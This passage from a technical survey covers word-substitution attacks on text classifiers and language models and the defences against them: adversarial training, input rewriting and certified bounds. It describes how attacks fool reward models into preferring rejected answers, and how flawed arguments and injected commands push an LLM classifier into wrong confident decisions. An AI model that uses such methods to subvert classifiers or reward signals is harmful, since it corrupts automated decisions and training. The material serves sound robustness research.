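TextFooler next looks up the 50 nearest neighbours of "moving" in word vectors adjusted to push antonyms apart. Jin and colleagues give 0.7 as the minimum similarity, but the version Morris and colleagues tested used 0.5. It drops neighbours with a different part of speech, then drops any that lower the sentence's similarity score too far. Suppose "touching", "stirring" and "shifting" are left.

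The classifier then labels the review with each of the three words in place. If any of them changes the prediction, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Suppose none does, and the probabilities of the original label are 0.81, 0.74 and 0.62. TextFooler keeps "shifting", which lowered the probability most, and moves on to "finish". If "completion" lowers the probability to 0.42, the attack ends with "A shifting film from start to completion."

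TextFooler prefers close synonyms only when several candidate words would change the classifier's prediction. Until then it keeps whichever word most lowers the score for the correct label, and here that was a synonym for the wrong sense of "moving". Jin and colleagues write that the similarity check compares the edited sentence with the original, but in their pseudocode it compares each new version with the already edited one, which would let small changes add up.

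TextFooler lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing an average of 6.1% of the words. This is the 85.0% success rate that Morris and colleagues re-examined. TextFooler also lowered a convolutional network's accuracy from 89.2% to zero. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the classifiers are old and the figures include every edit that passed the automatic checks.

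### Other proposals and other searches

Unlike TextFooler, BERT-Attack gets its replacement words from BERT. According to *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025), the attack masks a word, takes BERT's most probable words for the gap and filters them for similarity. It then replaces words in order of importance, much as TextFooler does. The filter is very important because an antonym can fit the gap too.

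Genetic attacks search with a population of edited reviews, combining and altering the most damaging ones over many rounds. Once a greedy search has chosen "shifting", it never revisits that choice, but a population can also contain a version with "touching", which may work better after another word changes. SememePSO, which takes its synonyms from HowNet, also works on many versions at once and moves them towards the best ones found so far. Both methods need more queries because they search more widely.

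### People attacking a classifier by hand

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowd workers to do by hand what TextFooler does automatically. Each worker received four IMDB reviews and tried to fool a RoBERTa classifier by replacing single words while preserving the meaning and grammar. The screen showed how the classifier's confidence changed after each attempt, and coloured the words by their influence on the prediction. Other crowd workers then rated the sentiment of the edited reviews without knowing the intended label.

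| Attacker | Success rate | Average queries | Sentiment preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 10.9 | 58% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 3,558 | 86% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 293 | 82% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 515 | 93% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 140,956 | 82% |

The query counts cover only successful edits that preserved the sentiment. Multiplying the success rate by the share that preserved the sentiment gives a rate of valid attacks of about 28% for people and 92% for TextFooler. These figures are rough because Mozes and colleagues left out texts whose average rating was exactly neutral. People were worse than TextFooler at preserving the sentiment, even though they had instructions to preserve the meaning. When the same workers could ignore meaning and grammar, their success rate was 86%.

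Readers found the successful human edits about as natural as the programs' edits. In a review that called a film "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen", a participant replaced "dullest" with "simplest", and TextFooler replaced it with "neatest". Readers still rated both versions as clearly negative, presumably because of the rest of the review.

The average of 10.9 queries for people excludes the queries used to colour the words. TextFooler used almost fifty times as many, but colouring a review means replacing each word in turn and rerunning the classifier, which takes about 200 queries for a 200-word review. Including these would bring people's query count closer to BAE's. People also had far fewer attempts than the programs, so their lower success rate doesn't measure how many valid attacks exist.

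### Training on attacked texts

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from edited texts with their original labels. In its ideal form, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of loss(f_θ(x′), y) ].

The inner maximum is the most damaging edit in the perturbation set. Finding it would require a complete attack on every training text at every step, so researchers use an attack that needs less computation or prepare the edited texts in advance.

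Ebrahimi and colleagues used a quick version of HotFlip that computed the gradient once and flipped 20% of a text's characters together. They then attacked the trained classifiers with the full beam search:

| Training | Error on unedited text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With character changes found without gradients | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With noise added to the character vectors | 8.03% | 87.43% |
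| With HotFlip's changes | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip's edits helped most and even improved accuracy on ordinary text. But the attack still worked on more than two thirds of articles. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the classifier being trained on edits from the quick version of the attack but tested against the thorough version.

Protection against one attack may not carry over to another. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained a DeBERTa classifier on film reviews altered by DeepWordBug, an attack that edits characters. Its accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1% to 37.4%, but under TextFooler it rose only from 17.8% to 22.4%.

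Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied this problem in models that give texts a score instead of a label. Some rank search results, and others, called reward models, score a chatbot's answers during its training. For a reward model, the attacker edits an answer that people had rejected until it outscores the one they had chosen. In a separate test, Tamber and colleagues inserted an unrelated sentence into the chosen answer and counted any rise in its score as a success. The success rates against a reward model with 3 billion parameters were as follows:

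| Training | Simple character and word edits | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| On simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| On HotFlip swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| On inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

The combined training also included perturbations in embedding space. None of the training included words proposed by a masked language model, and no method did much against them. In the search models that reorder results, training on simple edits slightly increased the success rate of attacks that insert sentences, from 21.1% to 23.0%. Attacks on the reward model with combined training took more steps on average, which is some progress that the success rates don't show.

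The training labels can also be wrong. If an edit turns "moving" into "boring" and the review keeps its positive label, the classifier learns to label a negative review positive. Chen and colleagues designed balanced adversarial training to keep classifiers from learning to ignore edits that change a text's meaning.

### Training against movements in embedding space

A classifier first converts each word into a vector, called its embedding. Embeddings are continuous, so unlike words, they can change by small amounts. Training can use the gradient to move the embeddings, up to a fixed distance, in the direction that raises the loss most, and teach the classifier to give the correct label anyway. This is the standard method for images, and it is much faster than searching for words that raise the loss.

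When adversarial training perturbs word vectors, most of the points it reaches don't correspond to any text. Training might protect a small region around the vector for "moving" while the vector for "touching" lies well outside it. An attacker has to substitute a real word, but can choose one whose vector is as far away as the constraints allow.

In Raina and colleagues' tests, two such methods, PGD and FreeLB, raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% with ordinary training to 19.9% and 19.5%, respectively. The gains were larger under typing edits, from 20.1% to 26.1% and 24.5%. A third method, ASCC, mixes the vectors of a word and its synonyms, for example 60% "moving" and 40% "touching", so that training stays closer to edits an attacker could make. It raised accuracy under typing edits to 26.8% but lowered it under TextFooler to 15.1%.

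### Rewriting the input

A defender can also leave the classifier f unchanged and rewrite its input. A program g turns the submitted text x′ into g(x′), and the system returns f(g(x′)). The program might correct spelling, replace rare words with common synonyms or paraphrase the whole text. If g turns the original and the edited text into the same string, the edit cannot change the prediction. For example, a spelling corrector that restores "movnig" to "moving" defeats that edit.

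A spelling corrector can also make an attack succeed. Suppose an attacker changes "A moving film from start to finish" to "A boving film from start to finish". "Boving" is one character away from both "moving" and "boring". If the corrector chooses "boring", the classifier will label the review negative, which is correct for the corrected text but not for the original. A reader might also be unsure which word the writer meant, so the correct label for the edited review is itself doubtful.

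Spelling correction doesn't change "touching", which is already spelled correctly. The defender could instead replace every word with one representative of its synonym group. But Jia and colleagues found that chains of synonyms can join "good" to "terrible", so the defender has to split each chain into separate groups. Two similar words on either side of a split then get different representatives, and an attacker can swap one for the other.

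Shill and Nandi paraphrased every document and found that heavier rewriting removes more of the attacker's edits, but also more of the evidence the classifier needs.

### How a test can flatter a defence

#### A small search budget

Tamber and colleagues ran two versions of the same attack against a search model trained on simple character and word edits. The smaller version kept 8 edited passages at each step and tried 8 variants of each for up to 128 steps, so it scored at most 8,192 variants. The larger version kept 16 passages and tried 16 variants of each for up to 512 steps, or at most 131,072 variants. An attack succeeded if it moved an irrelevant passage to the top of the search results.

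| Model | Success, smaller search | Success, larger search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.16% | 99.66% |
| Trained on simple edits | 9.28% | 78.01% |

The training looks like a near-complete defence against the smaller search, but the larger search succeeds more than three quarters of the time. The training did slow the attacker down, raising the average from 63 steps to 263 when each failed attack is counted as 512 steps. Excluding failures, attacks on the trained model took about 190 steps on average, so many of the successful ones would have exceeded the smaller search's limit. This delay is useful if a service can limit queries, but the edits that fool the model still exist.

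A larger edit budget makes it less safe to assume that the altered text keeps its original label. One of Tamber and colleagues' examples starts with a passage about trees, which is irrelevant to the question of whether caffeine is a narcotic. After a masked language model makes 113 swaps, the passage mentions rats "craving coffee". It is still nonsense, but it is less clearly irrelevant. Simple character edits usually produce gibberish, so keeping the original label is safer.

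#### An attack that ignores the defence

If a study finds edits that fool f and reports that most of them stop working after passing through the rewriter g, it has tested an attacker who doesn't know that g exists. A real attacker can query the complete system and keep only edits that still fool f after rewriting. TextFooler can do this without modification because it uses only the final probabilities. A gradient attack may fail because g outputs whole words and so gives no useful gradient, but a black-box search might still succeed.

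An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. Including g in the attack loop may not be enough, because some defences leave the predictions unchanged and only interfere with the signal that guides the search.

#### Extreme confidence

Raina and colleagues showed how easily this can happen. A classifier computes a number called a logit for each label and converts the logits into probabilities. With two labels, the probability of the first is

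1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)),

where d is the first logit minus the second, and T is a temperature, normally 1. Suppose that d is 2 for the original film review and 1.4 after a synonym swap. At T = 1, the probability of "positive" falls from 0.88 to 0.80, so TextFooler learns that the swap helped. At T = 0.01, the exponents are −200 and −140, and a computer rounds both probabilities to exactly 1. TextFooler can no longer tell a useful swap from a useless one.

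A very high temperature also hides the difference by bringing every probability close to 0.5. The temperature doesn't change which logit is larger in either case, so every text gets the same prediction as before. Texts that fooled the classifier before the change still fool it afterwards, but they are harder to find.

Raina and colleagues did this deliberately to a DeBERTa classifier trained on Rotten Tomatoes reviews. They also tested training methods that had the same effect by accident, because a step that rescales the gradients made the classifier extremely confident. To counter the effect, they had the attacker choose the temperature that makes the probabilities best fit a set of labelled reviews, search with those probabilities, and submit the resulting texts to the original classifier.

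| Classifier | Accuracy, unedited | Under TextFooler | Under TextFooler, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 17.8% | not needed |
| Same classifier, confidence raised | 89.0% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| DDi-AT, an adversarial training method from image research | 87.9% | 56.5% | 18.4% |
| PGD with rescaled gradients | 88.6% | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| ASCC with rescaled gradients | 87.8% | 54.3% | 15.1% |

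DDi-AT tripled accuracy under attack, but recalibration brought it back to about where it started. Without the last column, DDi-AT would look like one of the best defences in the study. Recalibration requires the attacker to see the logits, which many services hide. An attacker who can't see them can make the edits against an ordinary classifier and try them on the confident one. In Raina and colleagues' tests, this lowered DDi-AT's accuracy, but by less than recalibration did.

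They also found a smaller improvement that remained after recalibration. Training at a temperature of 200, which forces the classifier's logits further apart, raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8% and lowered accuracy on unedited reviews by one percentage point.

### Language models as classifiers

Many services now classify text with large language models, which may answer in words without giving the probabilities that TextFooler relies on. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) instead asks the model how confident it is and uses the reply to guide word substitutions. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) adapts TextFooler in a similar way, ranking each token by how much the stated confidence changes when the token is removed. But stated confidence is a coarse signal, and if a model reports 95% for almost every input, the search may fail for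 the same reason it did against Raina and colleagues' overconfident classifier.

The fullest recent test is *JevAdvBench*, whose main target, Jev, is built to return decisions instead of text. Jev answers questions such as whether a message breaks a rule, and gives a probability with each answer. The benchmark has 862 questions, and its attack searches for edits to the texts of only those that Jev answers correctly. Language models reviewed the edited texts and removed those whose correct answer had changed. Eight open models then received the texts found for Jev, with no new search against each model.

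| Edit | Wrong answers, Jev | Wrong answers, open models |
|---|---|---|
| Character edits | 24.1% | 6.7–12.7% |
| Synonyms | 9.1% | 3.2–10.4% |
| Paraphrase of a sentence | 8.0% | 5.3–13.6% |
| Flawed argument for a wrong answer | 77.2% | 55.0–96.0% |
| Command to give a wrong answer | 92.0% | 52.8–89.7% |

Repeating an unedited question gave a wrong answer only 0.17% of the time, so even the weakest of these attacks had a real effect. The paper's remark that small edits "barely move" Jev fits synonyms and paraphrases better than character edits, which changed almost a quarter of its correct answers. However, successful character attacks took a median of 578 queries, compared with 109 for successful synonym attacks. A service that blocks users after a few dozen queries would stop most character attacks.

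Much of the apparent progress from TextFooler's 85.0% against BERT to Jev's 9.1% could come from better filtering of the attacks, so it does not show that newer models have solved the problem of synonyms. The 85.0% includes many edits that changed the meaning, while *JevAdvBench* tries to remove edits that change the answer. Morris and colleagues' stricter attack succeeded against BERT only 5.3% to 13.9% of the time, about the same as the result for Jev. The tasks and checks differ too much to rank the two models.

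Some of the benchmark's labels may also be wrong. For 586 of the 862 questions, the reference answer is the one Jev gave consistently over ten runs. If that answer was wrong, an attack that corrected it would count as a success. A panel of three language-model agents agreed with 98.8% of the answers that originally came from Jev, so this probably affects few questions.

The success rate also depends on the search budget. On a sample of 465 combinations of question and attack, the first proposed edit worked 13.1% of the time and the full search 43.2%. For edits to characters, words and sentences, the first proposal worked only 0.8% of the time. A test that applied one random synonym swap to each text would have found almost no successful edits. The open models' results are lower bounds because nobody searched for edits suited to those models.

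Newer and larger models are not reliably harder to attack. Tamber and colleagues tested three sizes of a strong reward model with simple character and word edits, which succeeded 86.0% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 57.3% at 3 billion and 84.0% at 8 billion. *ZeroGAR* (2026) tested models that classify items in a network, each with a text attached. Textual attacks cut accuracy by about a fifth of its original value for the two kinds of model based on language models, and by 8.28% for models that rely more on the links between items. The loss was over 22% for three of the stronger language models and 16.09% for the older Vicuna-7B. *ZeroGAR* suggests that models which understand text better are also more sensitive to misleading text. This explanation fits attacks that use arguments better than attacks that use misspellings.

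The flawed arguments in *JevAdvBench* contain no instruction to the model. One question asked how many disposable virtual cards a customer could create per day, and the correct category was "limit". The attack added an argument that the direct answer had to be the account balance, and Jev classified the question as "balance" with a confidence of at least 0.96. Filters that look for commands hidden in a text are not designed to catch such arguments. Without the few arguments that contained command-like keywords, the attack's success rate was 77.6%, slightly higher than with them.

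Services often send uncertain decisions to a person, but attacks can still cause wrong automatic actions. *JevAdvBench* simulated a service that acts automatically when the confidence is at least 0.8. Of the answers that were correct and confident before the attack, 58.7% still passed this threshold afterwards, and 23.5% of those were now wrong. About 14% of attacked requests therefore ended in a wrong automatic action, and people had to handle another 41%. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut the error rate among automatic answers to 7.9%, but left only 37.7% of decisions automatic.

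## Certificates from bounds on each layer

A proof of robustness has to cover every text in the perturbation set, including those that an attack might miss. These sets are huge. A 100-word text with five options for each word has 5¹⁰⁰ versions, about 8 × 10⁶⁹, and a computer that classified a billion of them per second would need more than 10⁵³ years to get through them all.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) covers all the versions in one calculation. For each number inside the network, it computes a range that contains the number's value whichever version the attacker submits. If the final ranges show that no other label can score highest, the prediction is the same for every version. Researchers first used IBP on image classifiers. In 2019, Jia and colleagues adapted it to text, as did Huang, Stanforth and colleagues in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval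 Bound Propagation*.

### Pushing a box through the network

Suppose an attacker can replace "moving" in the film review with "touching" or "stirring". For each coordinate of the word vectors, IBP records the smallest value, l, and the largest, u, among the three words. These ranges form a box that contains all three vectors. With 300 coordinates per word, a 100-word text needs 30,000 ranges, however many combinations of words the attacker can make.

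The next step is to push the box through the layers. An affine layer computes Wx + b, where W holds fixed weights and b fixed offsets. Let W⁺ be W with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ be W with its positive entries set to zero. The output then lies between

lower bound = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper bound = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

The output is lowest when every input with a positive weight is at its minimum and every input with a negative weight is at its maximum. For example, if two inputs have ranges 1 to 2 and 0 to 3, weights 2 and −1, and no offset, the lower bound is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1 and the upper bound is 2 × 2 − 0 = 4.

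A ReLU, the most common step between affine layers, replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output never falls when its input rises, so applying it to both ends of the input range gives the output range. For example, the range from −1 to 4 becomes 0 to 4.

After the last layer, each label's logit has a range. The text has a certificate if the correct label's lowest possible logit is above every other label's highest possible logit.

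### Why certification can fail on a robust text

The box always contains every allowed word, so an IBP certificate is a proof. But the box also contains points that match no word. Suppose a word has the vector (1, 0), its only synonym has (0, 1), and the classifier's score is the sum of the coordinates minus 0.5, where any score above zero counts as positive. Both words score 0.5, so the prediction never changes. However, the box contains every point with both coordinates between 0 and 1, including (0, 0), which scores −0.5, so certification fails.

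This happens because IBP treats the two coordinates as independent, although one is high only when the other is low. It also happens deeper in the network. If two units both copy a value h between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other and adds 0.1, the true result is always 0.1, but IBP gives a range from −0.9 to 1.1. Such errors can grow from layer to layer. Jia and colleagues suggest that this is a problem for LSTMs, which read a text word by word and carry a memory forward, because each early word goes through so many steps.

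The looseness of the box depends on how the vectors are oriented. Suppose the network first replaces each word's two coordinates with their sum and difference. The words become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the box around them shrinks to the line between them, where the first coordinate is always 1. The score becomes the first coordinate minus 0.5, which leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged. This score is 0.5 everywhere on the line, so certification succeeds.

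Jia and colleagues added a trainable layer that transforms each word's vector before IBP computes the box. When they left this layer out, or computed the box before it, their convolutional networks reached at most 52.2% certified accuracy on the development reviews.

### Training on the bound

We can also write the affine rule using the centre and half-width of each range. The half-width of the output is the sum of the half-widths of the inputs, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. In the two-word example, both half-widths are 0.5 and both weights are 1, so the score is 0.5 ± 1. The bound is therefore tight if synonyms have similar vectors, or if the weights are small on the coordinates where those vectors differ, but ordinary training doesn't reward either property.

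Jia and colleagues reward both by minimising

(1 − κ) × loss on the original text + κ × upper bound on the loss,

where κ lies between 0 and 1 and the upper bound comes from IBP. The bound is built from simple operations, so training can follow its gradient as it would for any other loss. In the example, training might move the two words to (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Both still score 0.5, but the half-widths are now 0.1, the score's range is 0.3 to 0.7, and the certificate exists.

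Training starts with boxes shrunk almost to the original word and gradually enlarges them. Using full-size boxes from the beginning lowered certified accuracy by five percentage points. Each pass through the training data takes two to four times as long as in ordinary training.

The method produces a different network, chosen partly because IBP can analyse it, and that network is less accurate on ordinary text. On unedited IMDB reviews, the convolutional network's accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. It reached only 86% on its training reviews, and making the network deeper or wider did not help.

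Jia and colleagues also tested a task called SNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker could change only the second sentence. For the simplest SNLI model, which adds up the word vectors, accuracy on unedited text fell from 83% to 79%. The attack in these results is the genetic one. The last column describes models with ordinary training, and the other two columns of figures describe models trained on the bound:

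| Task | Model | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Certified accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Average of word vectors | 70.5% | 68.9% | 0.8% |
| IMDB | Convolutional | 75.0% | 74.2% | 0.1% |
| IMDB | LSTM | 64.7% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| SNLI | Sum of word vectors | 75.0% | 72.7% | 2.3% |
| SNLI | Attention | 73.7% | 72.4% | 1.4% |

The robust accuracy of every model trained on the bound is known to within 2.3 points. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours.

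The attack still made the convolutional network misclassify some reviews, mostly ones it had classified with low confidence before the attack. Its confidence in the correct label had been above 70% in only 14% of these cases, compared with 92% for the ordinarily trained network. The successful attacks also changed only a couple of words, and failures that needed many simultaneous swaps almost disappeared.

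### Allowing only a few substitutions

Jia and colleagues let the attacker change every word at once, whereas Huang and colleagues allow at most δ substitutions. A box captures this limit poorly because it has a separate range for each position, and so includes texts in which every word has changed.

They replaced the box with a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle. Let x be the whole text written as one long vector. A substitution at one position moves x by a, and a substitution at another position moves it by b. For δ = 2, the corners of the simplex are x, x + 2a, x + 2b and so on, with one corner besides x for each possible single substitution. The text with both changes, x + a + b, is halfway between x + 2a and x + 2b, so it lies inside the simplex, while a text with three changes lies outside.

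The method passes every corner through the first affine layer and records the smallest and largest value of each output. This step alone would be enough in the two-word example, because both words score 0.5. Ordinary IBP then computes bounds for the remaining layers. Huang and colleagues count two passes through the network per text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that the first layers must also process every substitution, which can take tens of thousands of passes if the text is long and the alphabet is large.

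The tests used small convolutional networks on AG News and on SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Synonyms came from the paraphrase database PPDB. For typing errors, each letter could change into one particular neighbour on the keyboard. These sets are small enough to check completely. For example, "you've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, so it has 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951 versions with one to three typing errors. The largest set for any SST sentence had about 1.4 million. Checking every version gives the exact robust accuracy, which is hardly ever available:

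| Texts and edits | Training | Unedited | Under HotFlip | Every version checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, up to 3 typing errors | Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| | On the bound | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| SST, up to 3 synonyms | Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| | On the bound | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
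| AG News, up to 2 typing errors | Ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| | On the bound | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

The last column gives accuracy proved by exhaustion, without IBP. Huang and colleagues plot the accuracy that IBP certifies but do not tabulate it. They describe this accuracy as comparable to the exhaustive figure for a network trained on the IBP bound, and the bound as very loose for other networks.

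Adversarial training looked almost as good as training on the bound until every version of each text was checked. On SST with typing errors, about two thirds of the texts that HotFlip failed to break had some other combination of errors that changed the prediction. In one example that HotFlip missed, changing "seen" to "sern" switched the prediction for a sentence containing "million times" from negative to positive.

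The case for training on the bound is weaker for synonym substitutions. No SST sentence had more than 5,136 versions, and adversarial training came within two points of the robust accuracy achieved by training on the bound, with no loss of accuracy on unedited text.

Huang and colleagues also tried word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms closer together. These vectors raised the number of texts that IBP could certify by up to 33.2%, even for a network with no special training. This fits the explanation that widely spread synonyms cause much of the looseness.

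IBP has limits that better training can't remove. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that it needs inputs of a fixed length, which rules out insertions and deletions. Their own method, based on Lipschitz constants, allows both. If any character can replace any other at any position, the box around the inputs contains every text of that length, and no useful certificate is possible. Work on boxes has therefore relied on short lists of substitutes, which may not preserve the correct label.

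### Why attention is harder

These networks are far simpler than transformers, the family that includes BERT and today's large language models. A transformer's central operation is attention, which computes three vectors for every word, called the query, the key and the value. The dot product of a word's query with each word's key gives a score. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the word's new vector is the weighted average of all the values.

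An affine layer multiplies uncertain inputs by fixed weights, but attention multiplies uncertain quantities by each other, because a substitution can change the queries, keys and values together. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) attributes the lack of exact verification for transformers until then to this dot product between variables and to the softmax step. It replaces softmax with a simpler function, sparsemax, and calls the result an interim solution.

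Jia and colleagues derived interval rules for both operations. The minimum and maximum of a product each occur at one of the four combinations of the factors' end points. A softmax weight is largest when its own score is highest and all the others are lowest. Both rules are correct, but they ignore the fact that the weights add up to 1. Suppose that three words each have a score between 0 and 1, and that all three values equal 1. The weighted average must be exactly 1. The interval rules bound each weight between 0.16 and 0.58, so they allow any average from 0.47 to 1.73.

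Every position in a transformer also depends on every other position. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) contrasts this with recurrent networks, where a step depends only on the current input and the previous step. Methods that track all the dependencies between positions are slow.

### Lines and zonotopes

The 2020 method replaces ranges with linear bounds. For each number in the network, it finds one linear function of earlier values that is never above the number and another that is never below it. The difficulty is to find such functions for products. Suppose x is at least l₁ and y is at least l₂. Then (x − l₁)(y − l₂) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

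xy ≥ l₁y + l₂x − l₁l₂.

Suppose x lies between 1 and 2, y lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer computes xy − y. IBP bounds xy between 0 and 2, then subtracts a number between 0 and 1, which gives a lower bound of −1. The linear bound xy ≥ y gives a lower bound of 0, which is the true minimum. It is tighter because it uses the fact that the same y appears in both terms.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* derives its bounds as explicit formulas, avoiding an earlier method's slow search by gradient descent, and reports much tighter bounds than IBP. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) also uses such bounds in training. Its tests include sentiment classification with a transformer and an LSTM, using synonym lists built the same way as Jia and colleagues' and a limit on the number of replaced words.

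Zonotopes can also replace the box. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as a centre and several directions, called generators. The zonotope contains every point reached by starting at the centre and adding each generator, scaled by its own factor between −1 and 1.

The two synonyms (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie in a zonotope with centre (0.5, 0.5) and a single generator (0.5, −0.5). Adding the generator to the centre gives the first word, and subtracting it gives the second. The centre scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, and moving along the generator changes the score by 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The score is therefore 0.5 everywhere in the zonotope, which gives the certificate that the box could not.

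Affine layers turn one zonotope exactly into another, but products do not. Multiplying a + bε₁ by c + dε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the amounts along two generators, gives

ac + bcε₁ + adε₂ + bdε₁ε₂.

The last term is not linear, but it lies between −|bd| and |bd|, so one new generator of length |bd| can cover it. Each step like this adds generators and loosens the bounds somewhat, and the computation required grows with the depth of the network and the length of the text.

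*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, a tool that uses an extended kind of zonotope, with rules for softmax and dot products. DeepT was the first to certify transformers against synonym attacks on long texts in which every word could change. But testing every version one by one would have taken only 100 to 1,000 times as long as DeepT did, so the perturbation sets must have been far smaller than 5¹⁰⁰. According to the survey in *NLP Verification* (2024), DeepT works on much larger networks than the linear method of 2020.

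Bonaert and colleagues also report average robustness radii 28 times larger than the previous best. These radii measure distances between vectors rather than numbers of edits. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) also looks for the largest such distance. It covers only encoders, the part of the transformer design that BERT uses, and suggests that a certificate removes concern about synonym attacks within the certified region. This is true only of synonyms whose vectors lie inside that region. As with training in embedding space, the vector for "touching" may lie well outside a region around "moving", and even a region with a radius 28 times larger may contain no other word.

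### Growth bounds

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, bound how steeply the outputs can change. In their growth bound matrix M, the entry Mᵢⱼ is at least as large as the derivative of output i with respect to input coordinate j, ignoring its sign, at every possible input. It follows that

|Fᵢ(x′) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |x′ⱼ − xⱼ|.

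The prediction is safe if the correct label leads by more than the outputs can change. This bound is sound, but it can be looser than IBP because it ignores signs. In the two-word example, both derivatives are 1 and both coordinates change by 1. The bound allows the score to fall by 2, while IBP allows a fall of 1 and the true change is zero.

Training adds the sum of the matrix's entries to the loss. Each pass through IMDB takes 25 seconds for a bidirectional LSTM, compared with almost five minutes with IBP. This method also preserves accuracy on ordinary text. The convolutional network scored 90.2% on unedited IMDB reviews, compared with 81.7% with IBP training.

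The "84.3% certified robust accuracy" that Bouri and Saoud report on IMDB is accuracy under the SememePSO attack. They measure only accuracy on unedited text and under attack, and do not compute a certificate for any text. The 84.3% is the most favourable of three results. Under PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet, the same convolutional network scored 76.3%, only 0.4 points above IBP training.

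Turning the matrices into certificates would take more work. For LSTMs, the calculation covers only the last step in each reading direction. A word swap in the middle of a review affects that step through the memory carried over from earlier words, and the calculation does not bound how much that memory changes. For the convolutional network, the matrix stops before the layer that computes the label scores. The method may still be a good defence without a proof, but attacks can also fail because the classifier's output changes too little to guide the search, as happened with Raina and colleagues' overconfident classifiers.

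*S-GBT* adds a bound on the second derivatives, which describe how quickly the slope itself changes. Its tensor T has an entry for each output and each pair of input coordinates, and its guarantee is

|Fᵢ(x′) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|, where δ = x′ − x.

The new bound is never tighter than the older one, although the paper calls it tighter, because the first sum is already a valid bound and the second can only add to it. For example, F(x) = x² changes by 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. The largest slope on that interval is 2, so the older bound gives 2. The second derivative is also 2, and the new bound adds half of it, giving 2 + 1 = 3. Using the slope at the starting point, which is 0, would give the exact change, 0 + 1 = 1, but the guarantee uses the largest slope anywhere.

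The headline result of *S-GBT*, 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on the topic dataset Yahoo! Answers, is again accuracy under SememePSO. The classifier got just 63.3% of unedited texts right, and the 90.7% leaves out the rest, so the share of all texts that it classified correctly under attack is about 0.907 × 0.633, or 57%. The paper compares its 90.7% with 67.3% for growth bound matrices, a figure that Bouri and Saoud appear to have measured on randomly chosen texts, including those the classifier got wrong. On that reading, the comparison under SememePSO looks like this when both methods are scored on all texts:

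| Dataset and model | Growth bound matrix | *S-GBT*, as reported | *S-GBT*, share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 84.3% | 92.3% | 73% |
| IMDB, two-way LSTM | 84.3% | 92.4% | 82% |
| Yahoo! Answers, convolutional | 67.3% | 90.7% | 57% |
| Yahoo! Answers, two-way LSTM | 68.6% | 89.8% | 60% |

The same conversion puts the newer method behind the older one under the other two attacks as well, for both models and both datasets.

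## Certificates from random word masking and substitution

Bounding each layer's outputs requires access to the network's weights, and the bounds loosen as the network grows. Randomised smoothing avoids both problems by certifying a vote instead of a single run of the network. It classifies many random variants of a text and returns the most common label. A proof then bounds how far an attacker's edits can shift the vote.

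### From votes to a certificate

Call the network that classifies each variant the base classifier, f. For any label c, let p_c(x) be the probability that f gives c to a random variant of x. The smoothed classifier g returns the label with the highest probability. Certifying a text takes five steps:

1. Draw random variants of the text, for example by hiding most of its words.
2. Classify each variant with f and note which label wins.
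3. Draw a larger, fresh batch and count how often f gives that label.
4. Use the count to calculate a lower confidence limit for the label's true probability.
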